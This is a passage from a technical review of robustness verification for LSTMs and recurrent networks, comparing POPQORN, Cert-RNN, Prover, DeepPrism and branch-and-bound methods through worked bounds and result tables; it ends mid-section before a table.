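An LSTM's products take two forms. The input and output gates each multiply a tanh, which gives σ(x)·tanh(y), and the forget gate multiplies the old cell state, which gives σ(x)·y. The verifier encloses each product between two planes over the rectangle $[l_x, u_x] \times [l_y, u_y]$:

$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; f(x, y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u .$$

Interval arithmetic would be simpler, but it breaks the link between the product and its factors. Take the earlier example of a forget gate $f$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and a cell value $c$ between 1 and 3, whose product lies between 0.4 and 1.8. Now suppose that a later calculation needs the change that forgetting causes, $fc - c$. Intervals give a range from 0.4 − 3 = −2.6 to 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the cell value might seem to rise, although a gate below 1 can only shrink a positive number. The planes

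$$0.4c + f - 0.4 \;\le\; fc \;\le\; 0.6c + f - 0.6$$

give a range from −1.8 to −0.4 after subtracting $c$, and that range is exact.

Planes over a rectangle still don't account for any dependence between the two factors. A gate and the value it multiplies both depend on the same hidden state and the same frame, so many points of the rectangle may be unreachable. The small LSTM cell from Ryou and colleagues whose certificate failed by 0.11 is an extreme case. In its first unit, the input gate and the candidate content have the same pre-activation, $x$, which lies between −1.2 and 1.2, so the product σ(x)·tanh(x) ranges from about −0.21 to 0.64. The rectangle also includes the corner where the gate's pre-activation is 1.2 and the candidate's is −1.2, where the product is −0.64. The lower plane has to stay below the product at that corner, even though no input leads to it.

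Back-substitution later recovers part of the link between the two variables, because it rewrites both in terms of the same inputs. But it can't change the planes, which were already chosen to allow for the impossible corner. Ko and colleagues call this coupling of several gates "cross-nonlinearity" and list it among the main obstacles to verifying LSTMs.

POPQORN searches for each plane by gradient descent, gradually adjusting the coefficients to improve the fit. Ryou and colleagues criticize this search because it requires too much computation, running twice for every neuron in the LSTM, and because it isn't guaranteed to converge to the best plane. Later methods replaced the search with formulas or with optimization problems that can be solved exactly.

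### Zonotopes and shared noise symbols

Du and colleagues chose formulas. Their verifier, Cert-RNN, represents the uncertain values at each step as a zonotope, the shape that affine arithmetic produces. A zonotope is the set of all vectors

$$z = \alpha_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \in [-1, 1],$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the centre, the other $\alpha_i$ are fixed vectors, and the noise symbols $\eta_i$ stand for independent unknowns. Two coordinates that contain the same symbol move together.

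The 45-degree rotation shows the benefit of tracking shared unknowns. The starting square is $(\eta_1, \eta_2)$. One turn gives $\big(\tfrac{\eta_1 - \eta_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{\eta_1 + \eta_2}{\sqrt{2}}\big)$, and a second gives $(-\eta_2, \eta_1)$, which is the original square. Boxes double in radius over the same two turns because they don't record that both coordinates depend on $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$.

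A nonlinear function adds a new symbol. Cert-RNN encloses the function between two parallel lines or planes, keeps their common slope, places the centre midway between them, and gives the new symbol a coefficient of half the vertical distance. For the forget gate example, write $f = 0.5 + 0.1\eta_1$ and $c = 2 + \eta_2$. Du and colleagues' basic formula for products then gives

$$fc = 1 + 0.2\,\eta_1 + 0.5\,\eta_2 + 0.1\,\eta_3 .$$

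Subtracting $c$ leaves a range from −1.8 to −0.2. The upper end is looser than the −0.4 from the separate planes, because a zonotope's two planes must be parallel.

(The paper's printed formula omits the midpoint between the planes. As a result, its worked example puts an output between 0.99 and 1.37 when the true range is 1.76 to 2.00. The example's verdict survives the correction, and the results below assume that the software doesn't share the slip.)

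Cert-RNN comes in two versions. The coarse version encloses the sigmoid, then the tanh, then their product, so each σ(x)·tanh(y) adds error three times. The finer version encloses the whole surface at once and adds one new symbol. No single formula covers every rectangle, so Du and colleagues derive nine cases for σ(x)·tanh(y), depending on the endpoints of the two intervals, and three for σ(x)·y. Both versions replace the two-dimensional zonotope of the factors with a rectangle around it before choosing the planes, so their bounds also cover corners of the rectangle that the factors cannot reach.

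In their main experiments, Du and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into frames, let one frame change at a time, and used binary search to find the largest radius they could certify at the most vulnerable frame. The table gives averages over 1,000 correctly classified images for LSTMs with 32 hidden units. (The paper labels the networks by number of layers, but its two-layer example has two frames, so this number seems to count frames.)

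| Frames | POPQORN | Cert-RNN, coarse | Cert-RNN, fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0132 | 0.0187 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0132 | 0.0176 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0071 | 0.0095 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 |

The two versions of Cert-RNN differ only in how they treat products, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether the benefit of smaller errors compounds. The finer version certifies a radius 1.4 times as large as the other's at one frame and 1.8 times as large at seven, as one would expect if the benefit builds up over the steps. But its advantage over POPQORN shrinks from 23 per cent at one frame to 4 per cent at seven.

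The way a method encloses the products seems to matter more than the shape it uses to represent the result. In the table, the coarse version does worse than POPQORN at every length, even though it uses zonotopes. Du and colleagues instead attribute their gains to zonotopes, which preserve correlations, and describe POPQORN as relying on interval arithmetic, which does not. That description is hard to reconcile with POPQORN's derivation, which carries linear functions all the way back to the inputs.

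Cert-RNN's clearest advantage on LSTMs is speed. At seven frames, it took 91 minutes, while POPQORN took 1,523. On plain recurrent networks, it also certified radii 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as POPQORN's at every length. These networks don't multiply variables together, so the gain must come from something else, perhaps the linear bounds on tanh.

### Planes from a linear program

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover (R2 in an earlier version of the paper), allows the upper and lower planes to have different slopes. To find a lower plane, it picks 100 random points $(x_k, y_k)$ in the rectangle and solves

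$$\min_{A, B, C} \; \sum_k \big( f(x_k, y_k) - (A x_k + B y_k + C) \big)$$

subject to the plane lying on or below the surface at every sampled point. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in the three unknowns, so this is a linear program, and a standard solver finds its exact optimum quickly. As the number of points increases, the solution approaches the plane with the smallest average gap over the whole rectangle.

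The plane may still cut through the surface between the sampled points, which would make the proof invalid. Prover therefore computes the lowest value of

$$F(x, y) = f(x, y) - (A x + B y + C)$$

over the entire rectangle and adds that value to $C$. If the plane pokes through the surface by 0.02 at worst, for example, it moves down by 0.02.

Finding the lowest value exactly takes only a few evaluations. The minimum of a smooth function on a rectangle lies at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. For σ(x)·tanh(y), write $s = \sigma(x)$. Setting both slopes of $F$ to zero and eliminating $y$ gives

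$$s^4 - (2 + B)\,s^3 + (1 + 2B)\,s^2 - B s - A^2 = 0,$$

which has at most four roots to check. For σ(x)·y the interior needs no check, because the surface is saddle-shaped everywhere and a saddle has no interior minimum.

Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on a seven-frame LSTM, changing one frame at a time in ten images. Prover certified larger radii at every frame. When the first frame was changed, Prover took an average of 65 seconds per image, while POPQORN took 2,160.

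Prover's speech experiments directly compare linear bounds with intervals. Before a recording reaches the LSTM, the system squares the strength of each frequency and later takes a logarithm. With linear bounds for these two operations, Prover certified 86 per cent of recordings in a dataset of spoken digits against disturbances 90 decibels quieter than the signal, and 70 per cent against disturbances 80 decibels quieter, or one ten-thousandth of the signal's amplitude. With intervals instead, the shares fell to 61 and 20 per cent. The recurrent part was the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the LSTM's input, where intervals lose the correlations between values that linear bounds keep.

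### Flatter planes

Lin and colleagues argue that Prover loses accuracy by fitting the upper and lower planes separately. Their verifier, DeepPrism, considers the solid between the two planes and the four walls of the rectangle, and makes both its volume and its surface area small. The volume is the area of the rectangle times the height $H$, the distance between the planes at the centre. In place of the surface area, whose exact formula involves square roots, they use a tilt term $T$, which adds up how far each plane's four corners lie above or below its own centre. DeepPrism then solves one linear program that minimizes

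$$0.674\,H + 0.326\,T .$$

They found the weight 0.674 by trying values in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one that gave the highest average final margin.

By Lin and colleagues' formulas, though, fitting the planes together can't explain any improvement. Both $H$ and $T$ are sums of one part that depends only on the upper plane and one that depends only on the lower. No constraint links the planes, so two separate programs would give the same answer. The height isn't new either, since minimizing a plane's distance from the surface at the centre is the same as minimizing its average distance, which Prover does approximately using random points.

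The tilt term is new. For a plane with slopes $A$ and $B$ over a rectangle with half-widths $r_x$ and $r_y$, the four corner distances add up to $4\max(|A|\,r_x, |B|\,r_y)$. DeepPrism therefore allows a somewhat larger gap to get a flatter plane. Completely flat planes would amount to interval arithmetic. The slopes multiply the coefficients that back-substitution carries to earlier steps, so flatter planes can reduce the effect of early errors. DeepPrism's results may therefore come more from slower coefficient growth than from smaller gaps.

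Lin and colleagues compared the two tools on digit images in which every pixel could change by up to 0.012. Each tool bounded each product with one plane above and one below. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 |
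| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

A third tool, RNN-Guard, certified fewer images than DeepPrism or Prover in every configuration. DeepPrism took 11 to 22 per cent longer than Prover. Its lead over Prover depends heavily on the network, at 38 percentage points with 32 hidden units in one layer but only 7 with 64 or 128. The lead stays almost the same in percentage points between four frames and seven, but the ratio of DeepPrism's share to Prover's rises from 1.8 to 3.8.

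### Choosing planes for the final answer

A smaller gap at one step can lead to a worse bound at the end. Du and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their method, Cert-RNN, which minimizes the coefficient of each new noise symbol although the total range of the output may matter more. For tanh on the interval from −4 to 0, DeepZ, an earlier zonotope method, uses nearly flat lines and adds a new symbol with coefficient 0.50. Cert-RNN's steeper lines reduce this coefficient to 0.27 but pass on more of the input's uncertainty, so its output range is −1.54 to 0, compared with −1.00 to 0 for DeepZ. Which lines are better depends on whether the later calculation cancels the input's uncertainty.

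The same choice arises for the lower line under a ReLU. In the toy network that adds up its inputs, the first state is $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ with $x_1$ between −3 and 3. The lines 0 and $x_1$ both lie below the ReLU and leave the same area between line and curve. The line $x_1$ gives the exact lower bound on $h_1 - x_1$, which is 0, while the line 0 gives −3. For $h_1 + x_1$, the exact lower bound is −3, which comes from the line 0, and the line $x_1$ gives only −6. No rule based only on this neuron can choose the better line in both cases.

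Any line $\alpha v$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for such a neuron. Some well-known methods for feed-forward networks tune these slopes by gradient descent to raise the final margin. One of them, α-CROWN, is available in the software library auto_LiRPA. The resulting bound on the margin is valid for every slope in this range, so the optimizer can stop at any time without a soundness check.

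Products have no equally simple family of valid planes. Ryou and colleagues therefore compute several valid planes in advance and mix them. They cut the rectangle along both diagonals, which gives four overlapping triangles, two from each diagonal. They solve the linear program once with points from the whole rectangle and once with points from each triangle. Each of the five planes fits its own region best but has to hold over the whole rectangle. The lower bound that Prover uses is then

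$$LB = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \lambda_k\, LB_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1 .$$

A weighted average of planes below the surface is also a plane below the surface, so any choice of weights is sound. Unlike case splitting, in which the verifier cuts the range of values and proves each piece separately, Prover gives one proof for the whole rectangle. It uses the triangles only to obtain a variety of planes.

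Every product at every timestep has its own weights. Prover starts from random weights, computes the lower bound on the margin between the true class and one rival by back-substitution, and then adjusts all the weights together to raise the bound. It stops as soon as the bound is positive, or after 100 rounds. It repeats this for each rival class, so the search takes longer when there are many classes.

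On the small LSTM cell, mixing raises the lower bound on $h_2 - h_1$ from −0.11 to 0.01, which is just enough to certify the answer. For the lower bound on $h_2 = \sigma(o_2)\tanh(c_2)$, where $o_2$ is the output gate's pre-activation, the five programs produce only two different planes:

$$P = 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, \qquad Q = 0.13\,o_2 + 0.63\,c_2 - 0.17 .$$

$P$ has the smallest average gap over the rectangle, so the single-plane method uses it alone. After training, the weights on $Q$ add up to 0.69. According to the cell's equations, $P$ lies 0.11 below the surface at $x = 1.2$, where the true margin is smallest, and $Q$ lies only about 0.02 below. At $x = -1.2$ the order is reversed, with $P$ almost touching the surface and $Q$ 0.11 below it. Because the optimizer works on the final margin, it can take into account which of these inputs threatens the certificate, which choosing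 a plane by its average gap cannot do.

Ryou and colleagues tested both versions on digit images in which every pixel could change by up to 0.01. The figures in each pair are percentages of 100 correctly classified images.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | Single plane | Mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92 | 93 |
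| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 |

Mixing adds 30 points with three layers but at most 7 with one. As layers are added, the single-plane results fall and the mixed results rise slightly, which Ryou and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that deeper networks give the optimizer more weights to adjust because they contain more products. The difference also grows with the radius. At 0.013, on the two-layer network, the single planes certify 39 per cent and the mixtures 89 per cent. Mixing is slower. In the seven-frame comparison with POPQORN, it took 348 seconds per image, over five times as long as the single planes.

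Lin and colleagues added mixing to DeepPrism and tried other ways of dividing the rectangle. The next table gives their certified percentages for a two-layer LSTM with 4 frames and 32 hidden units. The last column gives each running time at radius 0.014 as a multiple of the time for four triangles.

| Regions | Radius 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 triangles | 90 | 72 | 45 | 20 | 1.0 |
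| 4 rectangles | 97 | 93 | 65 | 54 | 1.2 |
| 9 rectangles | 97 | 95 | 71 | 57 | 2.0 |
| 16 rectangles | 97 | 96 | 76 | 64 | 2.3 |

At radius 0.005 every division certifies 97 per cent, so extra planes help only when the problem is hard. The arrangement of the regions can matter more than their number. At radius 0.020, four rectangles do far better than four triangles and take about the same time. Going from four rectangles to sixteen adds another 10 percentage points but takes nearly twice as long. With two rectangles at radius 0.014, cutting in one direction certifies 86 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in the other.

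Once both tools mix planes, the large difference between Prover and DeepPrism nearly disappears. Lin and colleagues report that DeepPrism remains slightly more accurate but takes longer, and they explain that the gradient descent dilutes the effect of the original linear program. This weakens the simplest version of the case for tighter bounds, which assumes that the gap at each step is decisive. A method that starts from ordinary planes and chooses among them by their effect on the final margin does about as well as one that starts from better planes.

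### Short sequences

All the digit experiments on LSTMs use at most seven frames, and for every method tested, the certified share or radius is smaller at seven frames than at four. Ryou and colleagues find that the number of frames affects Prover's precision more than the number of hidden units or layers, and they attribute this to error that accumulates from frame to frame. Mixing planes reduces the drop only slightly: the certified share falls from 91 to 63 per cent with mixing and from 89 to 56 per cent without it.

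The adversary can choose from the same set of images whether the network reads them as four frames of 196 pixels or seven frames of 112, because every image has 784 pixels and each pixel may change by the same amount. This decline therefore can't come from a larger total budget, which longer sequences often give the adversary. Either the longer chain of relaxations adds more error, or the seven-frame network, which has its own trained weights, is really more sensitive.

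Ryou and colleagues' tests of one frame at a time avoid the second complication because they all use the same seven-frame network. For POPQORN and both versions of Prover, the certified radius is smaller for early frames than for late ones. This is consistent with accumulating error, since a disturbance in the first frame passes through every later relaxation, but it could also occur if the network responds more strongly to the upper part of a digit than to the lower part.

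Du and colleagues' results on plain networks don't follow this pattern. With 32 hidden units, Cert-RNN certified an average radius of 0.0157 at 2 frames, 0.0037 at 7 and 0.0270 at 14. The adversary can change only one frame in these tests, and a frame has 56 pixels at length 14 and 392 at length 2, so the adversary is much weaker at 14 frames. The results are still a reason not to infer a growth rate from a few separately trained networks.

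Results at four and seven frames are too close together to show much about what happens at 50. In the toy model, errors with growth factors of 0.9 and 1.1 were still hard to tell apart after 10 steps. Cert-RNN's finer treatment of products and DeepPrism's flatter planes both have a larger relative advantage as frames are added, as expected if errors compound. But a tool's certified share also depends on how many images lie close to its limit, so the ratio of two tools' shares can change even if the ratio of their errors does not.

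There is less evidence on longer sequences, and it supports better planes less strongly. The spoken-digit recordings used by Ryou and colleagues average 14.7 frames, and on them Lin and colleagues report single-plane gains over Prover of 2 or 3 percentage points at disturbances between −90 and −80 decibels. On a larger dataset with 35 spoken words, the gain is at most 2 points, and at −80 decibels both tools certify 3 per cent of recordings. The gain is larger on film reviews, where DeepPrism certifies 59 per cent and Prover 48 per cent at a radius of 0.07, but it falls to 1 point at 0.09.

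Mixing planes certifies about twice as many spoken-digit recordings as single planes do at −70 decibels. Ryou and colleagues also applied it to motion-sensor recordings of up to six seconds, in half-second windows, using an LSTM with four layers of 256 units. Mixing planes certified more inputs than single planes at every radius they tried.

Du and colleagues tested the longest inputs, web addresses averaging 48 characters. Cert-RNN certified an average radius of 0.0097 for an LSTM when one character's vector could change. This took 9,851 minutes, nearly a week, and POPQORN was too slow for a comparison.

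There is also a limit to what any pair of planes can achieve. Write the product as $p(x)\,q(y)$, where both functions increase. A plane's height at the centre of a rectangle is the average of its heights at two opposite corners. The upper plane must lie above the surface at the corners where both factors are low or both are high, and the lower plane must lie below it at the other two. At the centre, the planes are therefore at least

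$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(p(u_x) - p(l_x)\big)\big(q(u_y) - q(l_y)\big)$$

apart. For a forget gate between 0.4 and 0.6 and a cell value between 1 and 3, this is 0.2, and the planes given earlier for that example achieve it. If slack from previous steps widens the gate's range to 0.2–0.8 and the cell's to 0–4, the minimum rises to 1.2. Mixing can move the planes to where they do less harm, but the distance between them at the centre can't go below this minimum unless the verifier first narrows the rectangle.

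## The case for splitting into cases

A verifier can narrow the rectangle by splitting one uncertain value's interval in two and computing new bounds for each half. Every allowed input belongs to at least one half, so proving the property for both halves proves it for the whole. If the bounds for one half are still too loose, the verifier splits another neuron's interval within that half. Supporters of this approach argue that any single pair of lines leaves a gap over a wide interval, so computing time is better used for several narrow proofs than for one perfect relaxation.

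Researchers call this branch-and-bound. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) describe a family of these algorithms for piecewise linear networks and show that it includes earlier verification methods as special cases. Lin and Hong apply the idea to recurrent networks, where the verifier also has to decide which timesteps to split.

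### Splitting a ReLU at zero

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. If the verifier splits an unstable neuron's input interval at zero, neither half needs a relaxation, so the neuron's gap no longer adds to the total slack. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that once every ReLU is on a known side of zero, the network reduces to a single linear function plus a constant. Splitting is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

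In the toy network that adds up its inputs, linear bounds limit the rise $h_2 - h_1$ to 4, but the true maximum is 3. Splitting the second neuron closes this gap. If $h_1 + x_2$ is negative, then $h_2 = 0$ and the state cannot rise. If it is positive, then $h_2 - h_1 = x_2$, which is at most 3.

Splitting the first neuron doesn't help. In the half where $x_1 \le 0$, the first state is 0 and the bound falls to 3. In the half where $x_1 \ge 0$, the second neuron's interval is still [−3, 6] and the bound is still 4. A certificate must cover both halves, so the overall bound stays at 4.

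Early splits have an advantage in a recurrent network because they can tighten the bounds at all later steps. In the half where $x_1 \le 0$, the upper limit of every later pre-activation falls by 3, and the largest ReLU gap at step 2 shrinks from 2 to 1.5. An early split can also remove the slack that had pushed a later neuron's interval across zero. That neuron then becomes stable, and its relaxation is exact without a split of its own.

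### Where to cut a smooth curve

No cut makes tanh or the sigmoid exact, because no piece of either curve is straight. Zero isn't necessarily the best place to cut them either. Lin and Hong choose the point $p$ that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces:

$$P(p) = \int_l^p \big(\overline{h}_1(v) - \underline{h}_1(v)\big)\,dv + \int_p^u \big(\overline{h}_2(v) - \underline{h}_2(v)\big)\,dv .$$

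Here $\overline{h}_1$ and $\underline{h}_1$ are the upper and lower lines on $[l, p]$, and $\overline{h}_2$ and $\underline{h}_2$ are those on $[p, u]$. For a ReLU, the best split point is $p = 0$.

On the interval from −0.5 to 3, the best bounding lines for tanh enclose an area of about 2.04. Cutting the interval at zero reduces the total area to 1.23, and cutting it at 1 reduces it to 0.31. Cutting at zero helps less because the right-hand piece still contains the bend where tanh levels off, which straight lines fit badly.

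*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same measure in its verifier, GenBaB. GenBaB computes the best cutting points for a grid of possible intervals in advance and looks them up during the proof. The lookup table is built once per network, which took 761 seconds for an LSTM.

Lin and Hong note that their rule can never increase the area, because cutting at an endpoint leaves the interval whole. But a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better final margin, which is also true for single planes. They use the rule in their LSTM experiments but cut at zero in their algorithm for plain networks.

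They consider only neurons whose interval contains zero as candidates for splitting, which is harder to justify for smooth functions. On the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, tanh is so nearly straight that its best bounding lines enclose an area of less than 0.0001. On the interval from 0.5 to 3, the area is about 0.53, but a neuron with that interval could never be a candidate.

In an LSTM, one cut can affect several functions. The cell state, for example, enters both a tanh and the multiplication by the next forget gate, so Shi and colleagues choose its cutting point by adding up the areas for both. For a product, halving the range of one factor halves the minimum distance between the planes at the centre. In the earlier example where that minimum was 1.2, cutting the cell value's range of 0 to 4 at 2 leaves 0.6 in each half. More cuts reduce the distance further but never to zero.

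### Lin and Hong's procedure

The procedure starts with the linear bounds of POPQORN, the verifier by Ko and colleagues. If these certify the input, it stops. Otherwise it lists all hidden neurons, at every timestep, whose intervals contain zero, and ranks them by SHAP attribution.

SHAP explains a model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs or internal values. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each member of a team the average amount they add to its earnings across all the orders in which the team could assemble. An exact calculation for 64 neurons would involve $2^{64}$ possible teams, so Lin and Hong use an approximation based on gradients. They draw random sequences from the allowed perturbations as a background. A neuron's score is roughly the difference between its value on the original sequence and on a background sequence, times the gradient of the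 output with respect to that neuron, averaged over the background. If the difference is 0.2 and the gradient is 2, the score is 0.4.

The verifier keeps the five neurons with the largest absolute scores and sorts them by timestep. It splits the earliest one, then recomputes the intervals for all later steps and the bounds on the class scores in each half. If both halves pass, the input is certified. Otherwise the verifier moves on to the next candidate whose interval still contains zero under the new bounds. The published listing splits both halves again even if one has already passed, which wastes time but doesn't affect soundness. Lin and Hong allow at most 31 refinements, the number of splits in a complete tree five levels deep (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

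In the hypothetical two-timestep example, the bounds fall 0.03 short of a certificate. The verifier first splits the neuron at step 1, dividing its interval [−0.04, 0.09] into [−0.04, 0] and [0, 0.09], which removes that neuron's gap in both halves. It would next split the neuron at step 2, whose interval is [−0.02, 0.05].

The order matters because splitting the earlier neuron first can make it unnecessary to split the later one. Suppose the later neuron receives 0.6 times the earlier one's output, and its other inputs don't depend on that output. In the half where the earlier neuron outputs 0, the later neuron's upper limit falls by 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054, from 0.05 to −0.004, so it is stable and needs no split. Only the other half may need one, so the verifier finishes with at most three cases instead of four.

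SHAP scores are an imperfect ranking because they measure how much a neuron influences the output, while the slack depends on influence times relaxation gap. A very influential neuron with the interval [−0.001, 0.5] has a gap of at most 0.001, so splitting it barely tightens the bound. GenBaB instead estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound, using stored linear bounds to reduce computation. On a feed-forward network with sine activations, Shi and colleagues certified 9 of 100 images with an older ranking rule and 56 with this estimate. Lin and Hong measure how long SHAP scoring takes but don't compare it with another ranking or random choice.

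### How many certificates splitting recovers

Lin and Hong trained plain recurrent networks on two datasets. One was CIFAR10, small colour photographs that they cut into sequences of 8 to 32 frames. The other was handwritten digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen strokes. They took the first 50 samples for each setting. For each sample, they raised the radius $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, then tried splitting. They counted the sample as recovered if splitting produced a certificate at that radius.

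The table gives the number of recovered samples out of 50. In three settings, fewer than 50 samples failed the plain bounds, and the table shows how many did.

| Data | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 32 | ReLU, 64 | tanh, 16 units | tanh, 32 | tanh, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
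| CIFAR10 | 24 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Strokes | 30 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 9 |
| Strokes | 35 | 15 | 17 | 6 | 21 | 11 | 4 |
| Strokes | 40 | 13 | 17 | 7 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Strokes | 45 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 6 |

Recovery falls with sequence length in most columns. For tanh networks with 16 units on CIFAR10, it drops from 35 samples at 8 steps to 16 samples at 32 steps. But with 16 ReLU units, recovery on CIFAR10 hardly changes after 12 steps, and in two of the tanh columns it rises between 40 and 45 strokes. With 128 units, splitting recovers at most 6 of the 50 stroke samples at any length. Lin and Hong attribute the overall decline to the fixed budget, which removes a smaller fraction of the accumulated error when the sequence is longer.

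They also tested small LSTMs on digit images. Each cell below gives the number recovered out of the number that failed the plain bounds.

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

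Lin and Hong describe recovery as rising to a peak at two steps and then falling. Part of the rise occurs because more samples fail the plain bounds at two steps, which leaves more to recover. With 16 units, the share of failures recovered falls with each increase in length, from 85 per cent at one step to 16 per cent at seven. With 8 units, however, it rises from 55 to 78 per cent before falling to 30.

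Each recovered sample is one that splitting certifies and the plain bounds missed, but the gain may be small. If the plain bounds succeed at a radius of 0.050 and fail at 0.051, recovering the sample at 0.051 proves only that splitting extends the certified radius by 2 per cent. The test doesn't measure how much further splitting could extend the radius, and its counts aren't comparable with the shares that other papers report at a fixed radius.

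The fixed step of 0.001 may also make long sequences look worse. If plain bounds on a longer sequence first fail at 0.007, splitting has to extend the radius from 0.006 to 0.007, a gain of 17 per cent. Since Lin and Hong ran no attacks, some of the unrecovered samples may not be robust.

### The cost of splitting over time

The verifier has to bound each hidden unit separately at each step, so a network with 128 hidden units has $128 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ neuron instances over 32 steps. Five candidates are about 0.1 per cent of these. With 16 units and 8 steps, there are only 128 instances, so five candidates are about 4 per cent.

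The computation needed grows quickly as the budget rises. If $k$ neurons all need a split and no split makes another unnecessary, the verifier has to prove $2^k$ cases. Five splits give 32 cases and 20 give about a million. If 1 per cent of the 4,096 instances needed splitting, there would be about 41 splits and over two trillion cases.

Even when slack grows linearly with sequence length, the number of proofs can grow exponentially. Suppose that each step adds 0.01 of slack, each split removes 0.01, and the true margin is slightly above 0.30. At 35 steps, the verifier needs 5 splits, which means up to 32 proofs. At 50 steps, it needs 20 splits, which means up to about a million proofs.

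Real search trees are usually smaller because the verifier drops any case it has proved, and better bounds after one split may stabilize other neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) says that the search tree grows exponentially and that verifiers recompute bounds after each split to slow its growth. In a recurrent network that amplifies errors, an early split may also remove much more slack than a late one.

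But early splits require more computation. After a split at step 1 of a 40-step sequence, a verifier that uses full back-substitution must repeat 819 of its 820 substitutions in each half, compared with 190 after a split at step 35. Lin and Hong report that splitting always took longer than computing the plain bounds alone, and that tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks because the verifier must compute new lines for tanh in every branch. SHAP scoring also takes longer on longer sequences, but they found that checking the branches takes most of the time.

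### Carrying the split into the bound

A split simplifies the neuron and also restricts the inputs. In the half where a neuron is positive, only inputs that make it positive matter. Plain bound propagation can't use this restriction because it substitutes back to the inputs and then maximizes over the whole perturbation ball, including inputs from the other half. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on verifying systems controlled by neural networks, warns that simple neuron splits may fail to tighten linear bounds for this reason.

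The toy network shows the problem. In the half where $x_1 \ge 0$, the first state equals $x_1$ exactly, and the upper line at step 2 gives

$$h_2 - h_1 \le 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 .$$

With $x_1 \ge 0$, the right side is at most 4. A verifier that doesn't enforce this restriction also allows $x_1 = -3$ and gets 5, which is worse than the bound before the split. Here it could enforce the restriction by shortening the range of $x_1$, since the neuron's pre-activation is a single input. At later steps, a pre-activation combines many inputs, and its sign doesn't determine a range for any one of them.

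Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with Lagrange multipliers, which build a constraint into the function being maximized. In the toy example, $x_1$ is never negative in this half, so adding $\beta x_1$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can only raise the right side, and the result is still a valid upper bound:

$$h_2 - h_1 \le 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \big(\beta - \tfrac{1}{3}\big)x_1 \le 4 + 3\,\big|\beta - \tfrac{1}{3}\big| .$$

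The second step maximizes over all inputs between −3 and 3, as plain bound propagation does. With $\beta = 0$ the bound is 5, and with $\beta = \tfrac{1}{3}$ it is 4.

In a full network, back-substitution adds one such term at each split neuron, and gradient descent tunes all the multipliers together with the slopes of the lower ReLU lines. Any allowed values of the multipliers and slopes give a valid bound. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intervals, the best values give the same bound as a linear program that includes every split constraint. The method can also detect halves that no input reaches, so the verifier can discard them. Combined with splitting, the method gives a complete verifier for ReLU networks.

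Wang and colleagues' method is also fast, because it runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. On one set of feed-forward image classification problems, a verifier based on linear programming took an average of 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36 per cent of them. With the same rule for choosing which neurons to split, Wang and colleagues' method took an average of 226 seconds, ran out of time on 6 per cent, and examined about 500 times as many branches. Even so, it examined roughly half a million branches on average, which is only enough to fill a complete tree about 18 splits deep.

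Lin and Hong's published algorithm has no such multipliers. It records a split by narrowing the neuron's interval and recomputing the later steps. Some of its failures may therefore come from unused constraints rather than too few splits.

GenBaB uses the multipliers and extends splitting to LSTMs. Shi and colleagues tested it on the seven-frame digit network from Ryou and colleagues, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.01, and on two LSTMs that they trained on CIFAR10 with a radius of 1/255. For CIFAR10, they kept only images that simple linear bounds could not certify and an attack could not break. GenBaB ran for up to five minutes per image. The table gives the number of certified images, and its last column gives the number that the attack could not break.

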